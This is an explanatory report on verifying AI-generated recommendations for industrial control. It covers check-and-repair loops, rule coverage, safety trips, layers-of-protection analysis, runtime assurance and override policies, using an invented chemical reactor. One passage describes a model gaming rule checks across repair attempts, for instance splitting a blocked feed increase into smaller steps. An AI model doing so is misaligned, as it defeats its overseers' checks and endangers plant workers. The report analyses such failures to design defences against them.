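When a plan fails, Lim and colleagues' software sends it back to the model with the rule the plan broke, the chain of events that led to the violation, and a list of the available robots and functions. The model then submits a corrected plan, which the software checks again, allowing at most five repair attempts. The researchers ran each scenario twenty times and compared the results with plans from the same model when it had only been given the rules in plain language.

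| Scenario | Rules satisfied, model alone | Rules satisfied with check and repair | Average repair attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 robots, 3 parts, 2 rules | 50% | 92.5% | 1.8 |
| 3 robots, 4 parts, 3 rules | 76% | 92% | 2.2 |
| 4 robots, 6 parts, 4 rules | 50% | 86% | 3.9 |

Giving a model the rules is no substitute for checking its output. Some of the repaired plans were also unsafe. In the largest scenario, twenty plans with four rules each make 80 rule checks, so passing 86% of them leaves 11 violations. Between 3 and 11 of the 20 plans therefore still broke at least one rule. The software had detected these violations, so a plant could refuse the plans. The percentages measure how well the model repairs a plan, and the release check still has to block any plan that breaks a rule when the repair attempts run out.

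Other designs use similar loops. In *An LLM-Driven Workflow for Automated Process Control Strategy Generation and Tuning* (2026), a model that writes control software gets back its original instructions, the error message and the whole failed file. The checks cover syntax and whether the files fit together, and the paper acknowledges that passing them does not guarantee that the software does what was intended. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes a loop for plant faults that sends feedback to different parts of the system depending on the error. If the route to recovery is wrong, the feedback goes to the part that plans the route. If the route is right but a valve would have to move too fast, it goes to the part that sets the individual actions. This loop has a time limit, after which control passes to the plant's safety system. The reactor needs a time limit as well as a limit on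 attempts, because the temperature could run away before the fifth attempt arrives.

Repeated attempts also create a risk, because a model can learn to satisfy the wording of a rule but not its purpose. Suppose a rule blocks any single feed increase above 5%, and the tool proposes 8%. If it is told which rule it broke, it may propose 4% now and 4% in ten minutes. Or suppose a rule requires a sensor reading as evidence, and the tool attaches an irrelevant one. Both revisions pass, but the hazard is unchanged. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because the process only requires an output that passes.

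Repeated submissions also make it more likely that a harmful proposal will pass by chance. If a check misses 10% of harmful proposals and a tool submits five harmful versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, assuming the results are independent. Real versions resemble each other, so the true figure would usually be lower, but it rises with every attempt.

The problem gets worse if developers train a model on the results of the check. Bahrpeyma and Reichelt (2026), in *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation*, describe this danger in systems where a language model writes the code that scores another program's behaviour. A program optimised for a high score can exploit loopholes in that code, and they consider how to verify the code before use an open problem.

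A plant can limit the damage by capping the number of attempts and, as in sorting, measuring each change from the last value a person approved. It can also leave a few checks out of the feedback and run them only on the final version. The reviewer should also see the rejected versions, because a proposal that passed on the fifth try deserves more suspicion than one that passed on the first.

### Hazards that no rule describes

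The reactor's engineers may have set limits on feed, temperature and pressure but overlooked that a new supplier's raw material contains an impurity that speeds up the reaction. The recommendation would then pass every check, and the batch would still overheat.

Engineers can at least measure how many of the known requirements their rules cover. Lecomte and Germain (2026) do this for railway signalling in *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language*. Under the European Train Control System (ETCS), trains get their speed limits and permission to proceed from data sent by radio and by track-mounted transponders called balises. Wrong data can therefore send a train into a curve or a set of points too fast. In 2019 a French high-speed train running under ETCS passed through points at 165 km/h where the limit was 100 km/h. French accident investigators then recommended that evaluations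 of how such data are validated explicitly use verification, testing and formal proof.

Lecomte and Germain's company, CLEARSY, writes the requirements in the B method's mathematical notation, which uses sets, logic and arithmetic. One rule requires any two balises of the same group on the same stretch of track to be at least 5 metres apart. A solver checks every such pair and reports those that break the rule. The language model Claude drafted the rules and much of the software around them, and engineers review its work.

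The researchers listed 147 rules from four specifications. Only 43 can be checked from the track data, because the rest need fully decoded messages, a model of the train's on-board computer, or knowledge of operating procedures. When the paper appeared, they had written 22 of the 43, which is 51% of what the method can check and 15% of the full list. They have also written 60 rules for internal consistency and good practice, so reporting the total of 82 without the list of 147 would make coverage look much higher than it is.

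To test the solver, the researchers put deliberate errors in a track layout and ran 42 rules on it, which took about five minutes. Twenty-eight rules passed and seven failed, each on a deliberate error. The other seven returned "none" because the layout contained nothing they applied to. Many checking programs would count "none" as a pass, and a plant that did so would overstate what it had checked.

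The test shows that rules catch the errors they describe, but it gives no evidence about other errors. Evidence from realistic data is still thin. Three rules have run on one simulator database and found no errors, and the full run on three databases is pending. The paper's main example of the software stopping Claude is also modest. A simulator rejected a track scenario that Claude had written because two checksums were missing, which is a formatting error rather than a dangerous speed limit.

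The reactor's engineers could make the same kind of list from the plant's hazard study. For each hazard, they would note whether a rule already exists, whether one could be written with the available data, or whether a person needs to judge it. Reviewers would then check recommendations for the hazards in the last group. Any hazard missing from the study would also be missing from the list, so 100% coverage would not mean that the plant is safe.

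Engineers can reduce the danger from unlisted hazards by writing rules that permit only the region they have examined, such as feeds between 3.5 and 4.7 with the usual raw material, and block everything else. These rules would block the new supplier's material even though nobody had thought of the impurity. They also cause more false rejections, especially with a tool meant to find better settings than the usual ones.

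### Wrong rules, wrong models and false readings

A rule may misstate the requirement behind it. CLEARSY's solver multiplies distances by 100, so 5 metres becomes 500 units, and early drafts of the distance rules failed because they used unscaled values. A rule that required only 5 units would accept balises 5 centimetres apart. The company therefore has an engineer other than the designer review every rule against the specification. Reviewers reject a rule if it is stricter or looser than the text, uses the wrong units, or covers more than the clause requires. They also look at every reported violation before anyone corrects the data, because the rule may be wrong. Lecomte and Germain have not yet published how many errors these reviews find.

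Independent review is harder to maintain when the rules change often. Lim and colleagues use a language model to help translate safety requirements into logic, and their method assumes that an expert has confirmed the translation. They acknowledge that this assumption limits how well the method scales in a factory where requirements change constantly.

Ko and Lin's tests show what can happen without such a check. An operator asked one line to handle everything other than scissors first. The model turned this into "first come, first served", and the simulation reported no deviation from the priority rule because it was testing the wrong rule. The proposal failed only because the line was too slow. The automatic test script also made mistakes. It passed 18 cases, but when the researchers read the records, they found that four of these were failures. It also failed three correct responses. A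 reviewer should therefore compare the final settings with the original request, and engineers should try each rule on cases just inside and just outside its limit.

A simulator becomes inaccurate more gradually. As scale builds up in the reactor's jacket, the coolant removes less heat each month, but the model still assumes a clean jacket. It predicts a peak of 86 °C for a change that will raise the reactor to 93 °C. Ko and Lin warn that several checks using the same model may all accept the same mistake, and they call for independent physical measurements to calibrate the model. Li and colleagues test a range of parameter values, which protects the line only if the true values lie within that range. They also re-estimate their model from operating data during downtime. For the reactor, engineers could compare each predicted peak with the measured one and stop relying on the simulation when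 the gap exceeds a set limit.

Software can apply a correct rule correctly and still approve an unsafe recommendation if a sensor reading is wrong. Suppose the maximum feed is 5.0 with coolant at 15 °C and 4.4 with coolant at 25 °C. If the coolant thermometer sticks at 15 while the water warms to 25, the software approves a feed of 4.6 even though the limit is now 4.4. Checking the time stamp does not reveal the fault, because a stuck sensor can send a new reading every second. A second thermometer would reveal it, and calculating the heat the coolant carries away might too. If the two sources disagree, the safe course is to apply the stricter limit or send the proposal to an engineer.

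Published studies of language models in manufacturing control seldom address these questions. Bahrpeyma and Reichelt tabulated nine works in their 2026 review, and none of those specific to manufacturing reported formal safety verification of the model's output before execution. Eight of the nine ran only in simulation, and the ninth used small tabletop robots on a task unrelated to manufacturing. The sample is small and includes a scheduling method with no language model and a study of energy trading, and Bahrpeyma and Reichelt do not claim it is complete. Lim and colleagues' work, which is not among the nine, does verify plans formally. Still, a manufacturer that buys such a tool can expect little published evidence about how well its checks work, and would have to insert errors deliberately and count how many the checks miss.

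## Protection on the machine that acts whatever was approved

All the checks described so far happen before a recommendation takes effect, and one false sensor reading can defeat several of them. The reactor's last defence is the separately wired temperature switch on the feed valve.

### From sensor to safe state

An interlock prevents two conditions from occurring together. A lift cannot move while its doors are open, and a robot cannot start while the gate to its work area is open. Where a failure could kill someone, process plants use a safety instrumented system. Its only job is to bring the plant to a safe state when a measurement passes a limit. On the reactor, it works in four steps:

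1. A dedicated sensor measures the temperature in the tank.
2. A logic solver, which is a small controller with a fixed program, compares the reading with the trip limit of 100 °C.
3. Above the limit, it cuts the power to the final element, the device that acts on the plant. Here that is a feed valve that air pressure holds open against a spring. Without power the air escapes and the spring shuts the valve, so a power cut also stops the feed.
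4. The reaction uses up what is left in the tank, and the temperature falls. The feed stays off until a person resets the system.

These steps take time. If the sensor lags by 20 seconds, the valve needs 10 seconds to close, and the reactor is warming by 2 °C a minute, the reactor gains another degree before the feed stops. Engineers therefore set the limit well below the temperature at which the reaction runs away.

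The protection system has its own sensor, logic and valve because it often has to protect against a fault in the ordinary controls. If both relied on one thermometer and it stuck at 80 °C, the controller would keep feeding the reactor and the trip would never act. Separation doesn't guarantee safety, though. In December 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot in England after its level gauge stuck, and the vapour exploded. The separate high-level switch that should have stopped the filling also failed. According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the gauge system could also warn of a tank level moving the wrong way, but the operators had not been using that function properly.

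An AI tool should stay outside the safety system for the same reason. Engineers can thoroughly test a small fixed program but not a language model. A tool with write access could also raise the trip limit, by mistake or because an attacker had manipulated it. CISA and its partner agencies prefer designs that send data out to the AI system without giving it permanent access to the plant's network.

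### How often a trip fails

If the valve has stuck or the sensor has drifted since the last test, a trip may fail when it is needed. The chance of such a failure is called the trip's probability of failure on demand. The international standards IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 use this probability to define four safety integrity levels (SIL) for functions that have to act no more than once a year.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand |
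|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

For a simple chain of devices, a common approximation is

probability of failure on demand ≈ λT / 2

where λ is the number of dangerous, unnoticed failures per year and T is the time between tests in years. The division by two reflects that a failure is equally likely at any time, so on average it lasts half the interval before a test reveals it.

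Suppose the reactor's sensor has a λ of 0.003, the logic solver 0.001 and the valve 0.006, which makes 0.01 for the chain. With a test every year, the probability is 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 range. With a test every four years, the probability rises to 0.02 and the same equipment drops to SIL 1. If nobody tested it for twenty years, the average probability would be about 0.1. This is a concern with old equipment. The Joint Research Centre reports that the Buncefield tank originally had a high-level switch that staff could not check. A low probability is not enough to earn a SIL, because the standards also set requirements for how engineers design and maintain the system.

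### From initiating event to residual frequency

Layers of protection analysis (LOPA) estimates how often an accident will happen despite the safeguards. It takes one cause and one consequence at a time and multiplies the frequency of the cause by the probability that each independent layer fails:

residual frequency = initiating frequency × P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ

Aqua Energy Expo's *Basic Introduction to SIL Assessment using Layers of Protection Analysis LOPA* (2023) gives the example of an event that would happen 2.5 times a year without protection. One layer of protection reduces the frequency by a factor of 10 and another by a factor of 100, which leaves 0.0025 events a year.

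For the invented reactor, the cause is a coolant pump failure and the consequence is a runaway reaction that bursts the tank and kills someone. The company tolerates this at most once in 100,000 years, or 0.00001 times a year.

| Event or layer | Initiating frequency or probability of failure | Remaining frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Coolant pump fails | 0.1 a year | 0.1 |
| Operator answers the alarm and stops the feed pump | 0.1 | 0.01 |
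| Trip shuts the feed valve | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| Relief vent releases the pressure | 0.1 | 0.000005 |

The result is one accident in 200,000 years, which meets the target. Without the operator, it would be one in 20,000 years, and the trip's probability of failure would have to fall from 0.005 to 0.001 to meet the target.

An AI tool adds another initiating event. If harmful recommendations get through the earlier gates and overheat the reactor twice a year, the accident frequency with the same layers is 2 × 0.1 × 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0001 a year, ten times the target. If the operator who should answer the alarm also approved the change, the operator's response is not independent of the cause and cannot be counted as a protection layer. The frequency is then 0.001 a year, a hundred times the target. The SIL table above no longer applies either, because it covers only functions that act at most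 once a year. For more frequent demands, the standards use the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

A plant that adds such a tool should therefore redo this analysis and count how often the trip activates. More trips after the plant adds the tool would suggest that the earlier gates are letting harmful recommendations through, even if nobody has been hurt.

The result of a LOPA depends on its assumptions. ABB's *Beyond LOPA* describes a batch reactor for which another firm's analysis had wrongly assumed independence. Two instrumented functions together appeared to perform well beyond SIL 4, and the regulator's inspector readily noticed the flaw. The analysis had also ignored the separate phases of the batch, which can fail in different ways. ABB has a commercial interest because it sells such reviews, but the error is easy to make because the formula gives a precise-looking answer for any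 inputs. Process Improvement Institute's *Key Issues after 30 Years of implementing LOPA* (2026) points out that the analyst must also judge the severity of the consequence correctly.

### When an operator's response counts

Analysts commonly assume a 0.1 probability that an operator's response to an alarm will fail. The alarm must not depend on the equipment whose failure started the event. The operator must be present, know what to do from a written procedure and practice, and have enough time and working equipment to do it.

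Suppose the alarm sounds at 92 °C and the reactor then takes eight minutes to reach the trip limit of 100 °C. If the operator needs three minutes to notice the alarm, four to find the cause and three to stop the feed, the response takes ten minutes and can't be counted as protection. IChemE, the British-based institution of chemical engineers, similarly says that alarm levels on fuel tanks should reflect the pumping rate and the response time. Setting the reactor's alarm at 89 °C would give the operator more time but cause more needless alarms, which can lead people to ignore alarms.

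In a reactor case study from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), the control building is about 15 metres from the reactor. A procedure that sends an operator from there to a valve beside an overheating tank may put that person in danger.

### Letting an untrusted controller run

A trip stops production, so operators want trips to be rare. Runtime assurance intervenes earlier, when a monitor predicts that safety could be lost. Until then, an untrusted controller, which may be an AI program or a person, runs the machine.

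*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out in a hard turn in May 2016. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its collision avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system repeatedly predicts the path this manoeuvre would take and starts it when that path comes too close to the terrain.

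This arrangement is called the Simplex architecture. Its monitor has to check future states as well as the current one, because a machine can be within its limits and already unable to avoid exceeding them. For example, a car that is 25 metres from a wall and can brake at 8 metres per second squared can stop in time only if its speed is at most √(2 × 8 × 25) = 20 metres per second. At 30 metres per second, it will hit the wall even if it brakes fully at once. The monitor therefore predicts the state after the proposed command and simulates the fallback from there. It accepts the command only if the fallback would keep the machine within its limits and bring it to a safe state. For the reactor, the fallback might be to stop the feed and open the coolant valve fully.

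Engineers have to verify the monitor and the fallback, but they need not repeat that work when a vendor updates the AI tool, which makes the method attractive for software that changes often. But Hobbs and colleagues say that the method should add to confidence in the main controller and cannot replace that confidence. The guarantee also fails if the real machine differs too much from its model.

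A verified fallback can be hard to build. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for one by checking complete plans. The main controller proposes a command, and a second controller builds a plan that starts with this command and ends in a state where the machine stays safe. Neither controller is verified. A monitor simulates the plan and, if it is safe, stores it and carries out the first command. If the plan is unsafe or the calculation takes too long, the machine continues with the last plan that passed.

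Mehmood and colleagues prove that this method keeps the machine safe whatever the two controllers propose, provided that it starts with a safe plan and the monitor accepts only safe plans, which requires an accurate model. They tested the method on simulated F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle, with a required separation of 1,500 feet. With three aircraft, the original neural-network system let two come within 175 feet of each other, while the new method kept them 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the new one changed the flight paths less. The logic works in simulation, but these tests did not include faulty sensors or an inaccurate model of a real machine.

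### Changing a command as little as possible

A switch to the fallback can be abrupt. A safety filter instead looks for the command closest to the proposed one that keeps the machine safe. In the form that Hobbs and colleagues give, it solves

u_act = argmin ‖u − u_des‖², over all u in U

subject to aᵢ(x)u + bᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, N

Here u_des is the proposed command, u_act is the command the machine carries out, and U contains the commands the equipment can physically perform. The machine's state, x, includes its temperature, and a and b express each safety condition as a limit on the command. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) applied this kind of filter to cruise control and lane keeping in simulation.

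Suppose scale in the reactor's jacket has reduced the cooling. The temperature T is now steady at a feed of 4.0 cubic metres an hour, and each extra cubic metre an hour warms the tank by 0.5 °C a minute. Engineers want to stay below 90 °C, so they let the tank warm each minute by at most 5% of the remaining distance to 90. The condition becomes

−0.5u + 2 + 0.05(90 − T) ≥ 0

The AI tool proposes a feed of 4.6.

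| Temperature | Highest feed allowed | Feed carried out |
|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| 86 °C | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 90 °C | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The filter doesn't change the proposal at 80 °C and reduces it gradually as the reactor warms. The calculation depends on knowing how well the jacket cools. If the filter's model still assumed a clean jacket and used 2.4 instead of 2, the reactor would settle at 98 °C. The trip at 100 °C doesn't use this model, so a plant with a safety filter still needs the trip.

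Some conditions also have no solution. If the coolant pump fails and the material already in the tank warms it by 0.5 °C a minute without any feed, the condition at 86 °C requires a feed of −0.6 or less, which no valve can deliver. Engineers therefore have to show that the filter can find a permissible command from every state they call safe. A filter can also create resting points that nobody wanted, as the title of *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) states. For example, a robot might stop safely in front of an obstacle and never reach its destination.

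### What standards bodies and security agencies say about AI

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), describes three ways of combining AI with safety functions. AI can be part of a safety function, as in a camera system that stops a robot when it detects a person. A conventional safety function can guard equipment that AI controls, as the trip does on the reactor. AI can also help engineers design safety functions. The British Standards Institution's catalogue lists the report as current, but as a technical report it gives information and sets no requirements.

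A three-part specification, TS 22440, is meant to supply the requirements. ISO/IEC registered the parts on requirements and guidance as projects in May 2024. The comment period for a committee draft of the third part, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project record. *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards institute DIN's entry for the first part, describes it as a supplement to existing functional-safety standards. The reactor's plant can build the trip without waiting for TS 22440, because the trip contains no AI and the existing standards already cover it. A manufacturer that wants to put AI inside the trip has much less guidance.

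In joint guidance from December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for systems that run physical equipment. They cite the models' unreliability and fabricated information. They also recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without human involvement and making sure that any process using AI can fall back to conventional automation or manual operation. Companies should decide in advance how poor the AI's results must be to require that fallback.

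The guidance is voluntary and does not reject all AI near safety functions. The uses it lists include small predictive models that run on local controllers and help maintain a known safe state. It also warns that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards for critical infrastructure, and that current AI standards mostly concern office and business computing.

### When stopping is no answer

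A trip protects only against the hazard it measures. The temperature switch won't prevent the wrong feed ratio from spoiling a batch at 80 °C.

A trip can also cause harm. Suddenly closing a valve can send a pressure surge through the pipe, and a robot that loses power may drop what it is carrying unless brakes hold its arm. The F-16 system's requirements rank doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. For instance, automatic recovery must not start during landing or aerial refuelling. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off.

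Using three sensors and tripping when any two agree can reduce false trips without giving up much protection. If each sensor has a 2% chance of missing a real overheating, the chance that at least two miss it is about 0.12%, assuming they fail independently. One false high reading no longer stops the plant, but a problem that affects all three sensors, such as a calibration error, makes the arrangement ineffective.

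Some processes have no simple safe state. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so Mehmood and colleagues' simulated F-16s start with a stored plan to fly in circles. Any later plan must end with their wings nearly level and the aircraft moving apart. A reactor that holds a lot of unreacted material can keep heating after the feed valve closes. Engineers then need another response, such as emergency cooling or a chemical that stops the reaction, or they must limit how much unreacted material the reactor may hold.

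Design errors are even harder to protect against, because no switch can detect them. Once a company has sold 20,000 cars with a brake bracket that is too thin, it can only recall them.

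## Rules people cannot override compared with rules they can

The plant has to decide whether the reactor's maximum feed of 5.0 cubic metres an hour is a hard constraint or a limit that a shift supervisor may override. A hard constraint holds even when a production manager has a late order, but it also holds in circumstances it wasn't written for. For example, the limit doesn't account for the amount of solvent in the feed. If today's feed contains more solvent than usual, each cubic metre releases less heat, and the limit blocks a feed rate that the jacket could easily cool. The operator who prepared the feed knows about the extra solvent but may be wrong about how much it helps.

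### When each kind of rule does better

A small calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a rule blocks 100 recommendations. Blocking a sound one costs 1 unit of lost output, and releasing a harmful one costs 100 units, roughly a spoiled batch. With a hard constraint, the cost is simply the number of sound recommendations blocked. With an overridable rule, a person releases some recommendations of both kinds:

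cost = sound ones still blocked × 1 + harmful ones released × 100

| Of the 100 blocked | What the person releases | Cost of hard constraint | Cost of overridable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 sound, 90 harmful | 80% of sound, 5% of harmful | 10 | 452 |
| 90 sound, 10 harmful | 80% of sound, 5% of harmful | 90 | 68 |
| 90 sound, 10 harmful | 80% of sound, 20% of harmful | 90 | 218 |

Letting a person override the rule does less damage than a hard constraint only when legitimate exceptions are common and the person rarely releases a harmful recommendation. The cost of each harmful release matters just as much. If it were 10,000 units instead of 100, the overridable rule in the middle row would cost 5,018 units, compared with 90 for the hard constraint.

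Engineers who understand a hazard well enough to calculate the heat balance can set a limit that few sound proposals exceed. If they are guessing at the limit, they do not know how many sound proposals it blocks. A strict limit may still be right for a poorly understood hazard if the harm would be grave and delay would cause few problems.

A fixed rule has to deal with a hazard that develops in two seconds, because a person has no time to weigh it. But if a hard constraint wrongly blocks an urgent remedy, there is no time to change the rule. Hard constraints are therefore suited to blocking actions that would take the plant away from a known safe state. They are dangerous where they could block actions that would return it to that state, such as stopping the feed after a loss of cooling.

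### A randomised trial in two hospitals

The closest randomised comparison comes from hospital prescribing. Brian Strom and colleagues (2010) tested an alert in the ordering software of two academic medical centres in Philadelphia. It warned against combining warfarin, which slows blood clotting, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because the combination can cause bleeding. For one group of clinicians, the alert was "nearly" a hard stop. According to HCPLive's *Do CPOE alerts do more harm than good*, they had to call the pharmacy to go ahead. The control group worked under standard practice, which HCPLive describes as a pop-up that was easy to override, while International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* mentions a warning from a pharmacist.

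The trial included 1,981 clinicians and ran from August 2006 to February 2007. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, reports that 8,826 prescriptions produced 342 alerts. The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 near-hard stops (57.2%) and 20 of 148 alerts in the control group (13.5%). At the control group's rate, the 194 stops would have produced about 26 desired responses, so the stricter alert accounts for roughly 85 more.

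The university's review board then ended the trial early, because four patients in the hard-stop group had waited too long for a drug they needed. Two had waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, some for up to three days. Accounts differ on whether the delays harmed them. Penn Medicine states that none of the four came to harm, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the alert "actually hurt people".

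The figures do not show how many of the 85 avoided orders would have led to bleeding, so it is unclear whether avoiding them justified the four delays. The measure would also count it as a success if a clinician gave up on a drug that the patient urgently needed.

The trial tested whether involving a second person makes people override less often. A call to the pharmacy could release the order, so the rule was not a hard constraint as this pipeline uses the term. In *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018) define a hard stop as an alert that either prevents an action altogether or requires a third party to override it. Their systematic review therefore covers both kinds of rule. In passages that TechTarget quotes, they report two studies in which staff accepted the stops well, one of which attributed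 this to how rarely the stops appeared. They also warn that a lack of user testing makes unintended consequences more likely.

If a rule that people can override is usually wrong, they learn to ignore it even when it is right. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites earlier work in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* puts the usual rate at about 90% to 95% and names irrelevant alerts as one of the main reasons for inappropriate overrides.

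Some of this should carry over to engineering. An engineer is about as tempted as a doctor to ignore a pop-up that blocks nothing, and a required phone call should make both of them think again. Delay is often less harmful in engineering. A patient with an infection cannot wait three days, but a proposal for a thinner bracket usually can. The reactor that has lost its cooling is more like the patient. The clinicians had also chosen the treatment they were ordering. An engineer may care less about a machine's proposal, and so may be less determined to get around a block.

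### Limits on what a pilot can do

Aircraft makers have built both kinds of rule into flight controls. On modern airliners, computers translate the pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces, and they can keep the aircraft within safe speeds and angles. On Airbus aircraft in normal operation, the pilot cannot exceed certain limits, however hard they pull. On the Boeing 777, the controls get heavier near a limit, but a pilot who uses enough force can exceed it. The Airbus design lets a startled pilot pull back fully to avoid a mountain without stalling, while the Boeing design lets the pilot override a limit that is wrong.

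The limit can be wrong because the data it uses are wrong. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, describes what happened to Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, on 7 October 2008. The aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. Three units supplied its flight computers with air data, including the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle is too large, the wing stalls.

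One of the units began to send brief false values, or spikes. The flight computers had a filter that compared all three angle readings. They normally used the average of the first two, but if either differed greatly from the other readings, they used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This handled single spikes but not several spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Two minutes after the fault began, the computers treated a false angle as real and pitched the nose down.

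The command lasted less than two seconds. It threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed there.

A limit that pilots could override would hardly have helped in the first pitch-down, which was over before anyone could have worked out what was wrong. A way to switch off the protection might have prevented the second, but the crew would have had to find the cause among many warnings, most of them false. The manufacturer first gave crews a procedure for the fault, but the lasting remedy was a better rule, which it made by redesigning the filter.

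The accident is a poor argument against hard limits in general. The investigators knew of no other case in over 28 million flight hours in which this flaw had pitched an aircraft down, and their figures do not show how many stalls the same protection had prevented. But the accident does show how much a hard constraint depends on its inputs. Peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations in the early 1990s had all missed the flaw. The faulty unit also marked its false air data as valid, so a check that rejects only readings with a fault flag, like the one in the reactor's release software, would have accepted the data. Because nobody can correct a hard constraint while it is acting, engineers should test its inputs more severely than those of a rule a person can set aside.

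### People who overrule algorithms

Companies have measured how well people do when they override an algorithm's decisions. These studies cover financial results, not injuries, and the people in them were not overriding safety rules. The studies are still some of the best evidence on when workers make better decisions than the software.

In an experiment at a retailer of car spare parts, Kesavan and Kushwaha found that merchants' overrides made the software's decisions significantly less profitable overall (*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, 2020). The merchants did better than the software for products whose sales were still growing, but worse for mature and declining products. A plausible reason is that a new product has little sales history for the software to learn from. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, which draws on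 data from a large retailer, is consistent with this explanation. Managers there improved forecasts when historical data were limited or uncertainty was high, but they could make matters worse when they faced pressure from other people or had misaligned incentives.

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in blocking overrides at Zalando, an online fashion retailer where an algorithm sets discounts and managers can change them. The first experiment covered 32,000 products in 12 countries and blocked only the overrides that a formula predicted would do relatively badly. Blocking them raised profits. The second covered 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked every override. Revenue fell, and profit did not change significantly. Overrides that the formula rated highly raised profits.

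So a company can do better than allowing all overrides or none if it can tell in advance which ones are likely to be good. Zalando's managers knew about new fashions that were not yet in the data, but they set one discount for all countries, while the algorithm could vary it by country. Similarly, the reactor's operators know about a leaking pump or an odd delivery of raw material, but they have no such advantage in working out how fast heat builds up at 93 °C. The plant could let them override the system because of a pump or delivery problem, but not because they disagree with its heat calculation.

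Frequent overrides may also mean that the algorithm's instructions are impractical. In *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied packers in Alibaba's warehouses. The algorithm chose boxes that would waste little space, but packers often switched to larger ones. The researchers still allowed this, but they predicted which packages would lead packers to switch and changed the instructions for those. They then randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. With the new one, the switching rate for the targeted packages fell from about 30% to 24%, and packing time fell by 4.5%.

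Averages can hide large differences in how well people override an algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who decided on bail with an algorithm's advice, and 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. A plant that records overrides and their results could check whether its supervisors differ as much, and allow overrides only by those whose overrides turn out well.

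Fixed limits can prevent some of the absurd algorithm failures that are usually given as the reason to let people intervene. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, mention pricing software that offered a textbook for $23 million and software that priced thousands of products at £0.01, which cost many small sellers up to £100,000. A person would have caught both mistakes by looking at the prices, but a fixed minimum and maximum price would have caught them before the first sale.

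### Guards that workers defeat

Many workers override the guards on machine tools, although nobody is supposed to. In the best-known study of the practice, *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, done for the German accident insurers, Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) asked 940 people, about two thirds of them safety specialists, how common it was. On average, they estimated that 37% of protective devices were bypassed at least some of the time. Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006), in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*, divide this estimate into 14% bypassed permanently and 23% temporarily.

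A later survey by DGUV, the umbrella body of the German accident insurers, questioned 839 people between 2020 and 2022 (*Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, 2024). It estimated that safeguards were defeated on 27.2% of machines. This is lower than the earlier estimate, but the two are not directly comparable because the earlier study asked about devices rather than machines and covered metalworking. For wood and metal companies, the new figure is 39.6%. More than half of the respondents nevertheless believed that the practice had declined over ten years.

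People defeat machine guards mostly for practical reasons. In the 2006 survey, 43% of the reasons respondents gave concerned time: working faster, pressure to perform, or higher output. In the 202 actual cases that inspectors examined, operators often said they wanted to work faster or see what the tool was doing, and in over 9% of cases the job required them to defeat the guard. Where operators had bypassed a guard for automatic running or for setting up, about 30% to 40% of the machines offered no safe way to do that work. Defeating a guard took 12 minutes on average. Apfeld and colleagues found that operators rated the resulting danger at 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 6, while inspectors rated it at 4.2.

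Managers often know when a guard has been defeated. In the newer survey, half of the respondents could name a case in which a superior had known. In companies that tolerated the practice, 36.8% of respondents reported an accident caused by it, compared with 17.9% elsewhere. Part of that gap may reflect company size, because small firms both tolerate the practice more and defeat more guards. *How to design machine guards to deter defeating of interlocks* summarises British research on computer-controlled machine tools, which also found supervisors "turning a blind eye", though in a small sample of firms.

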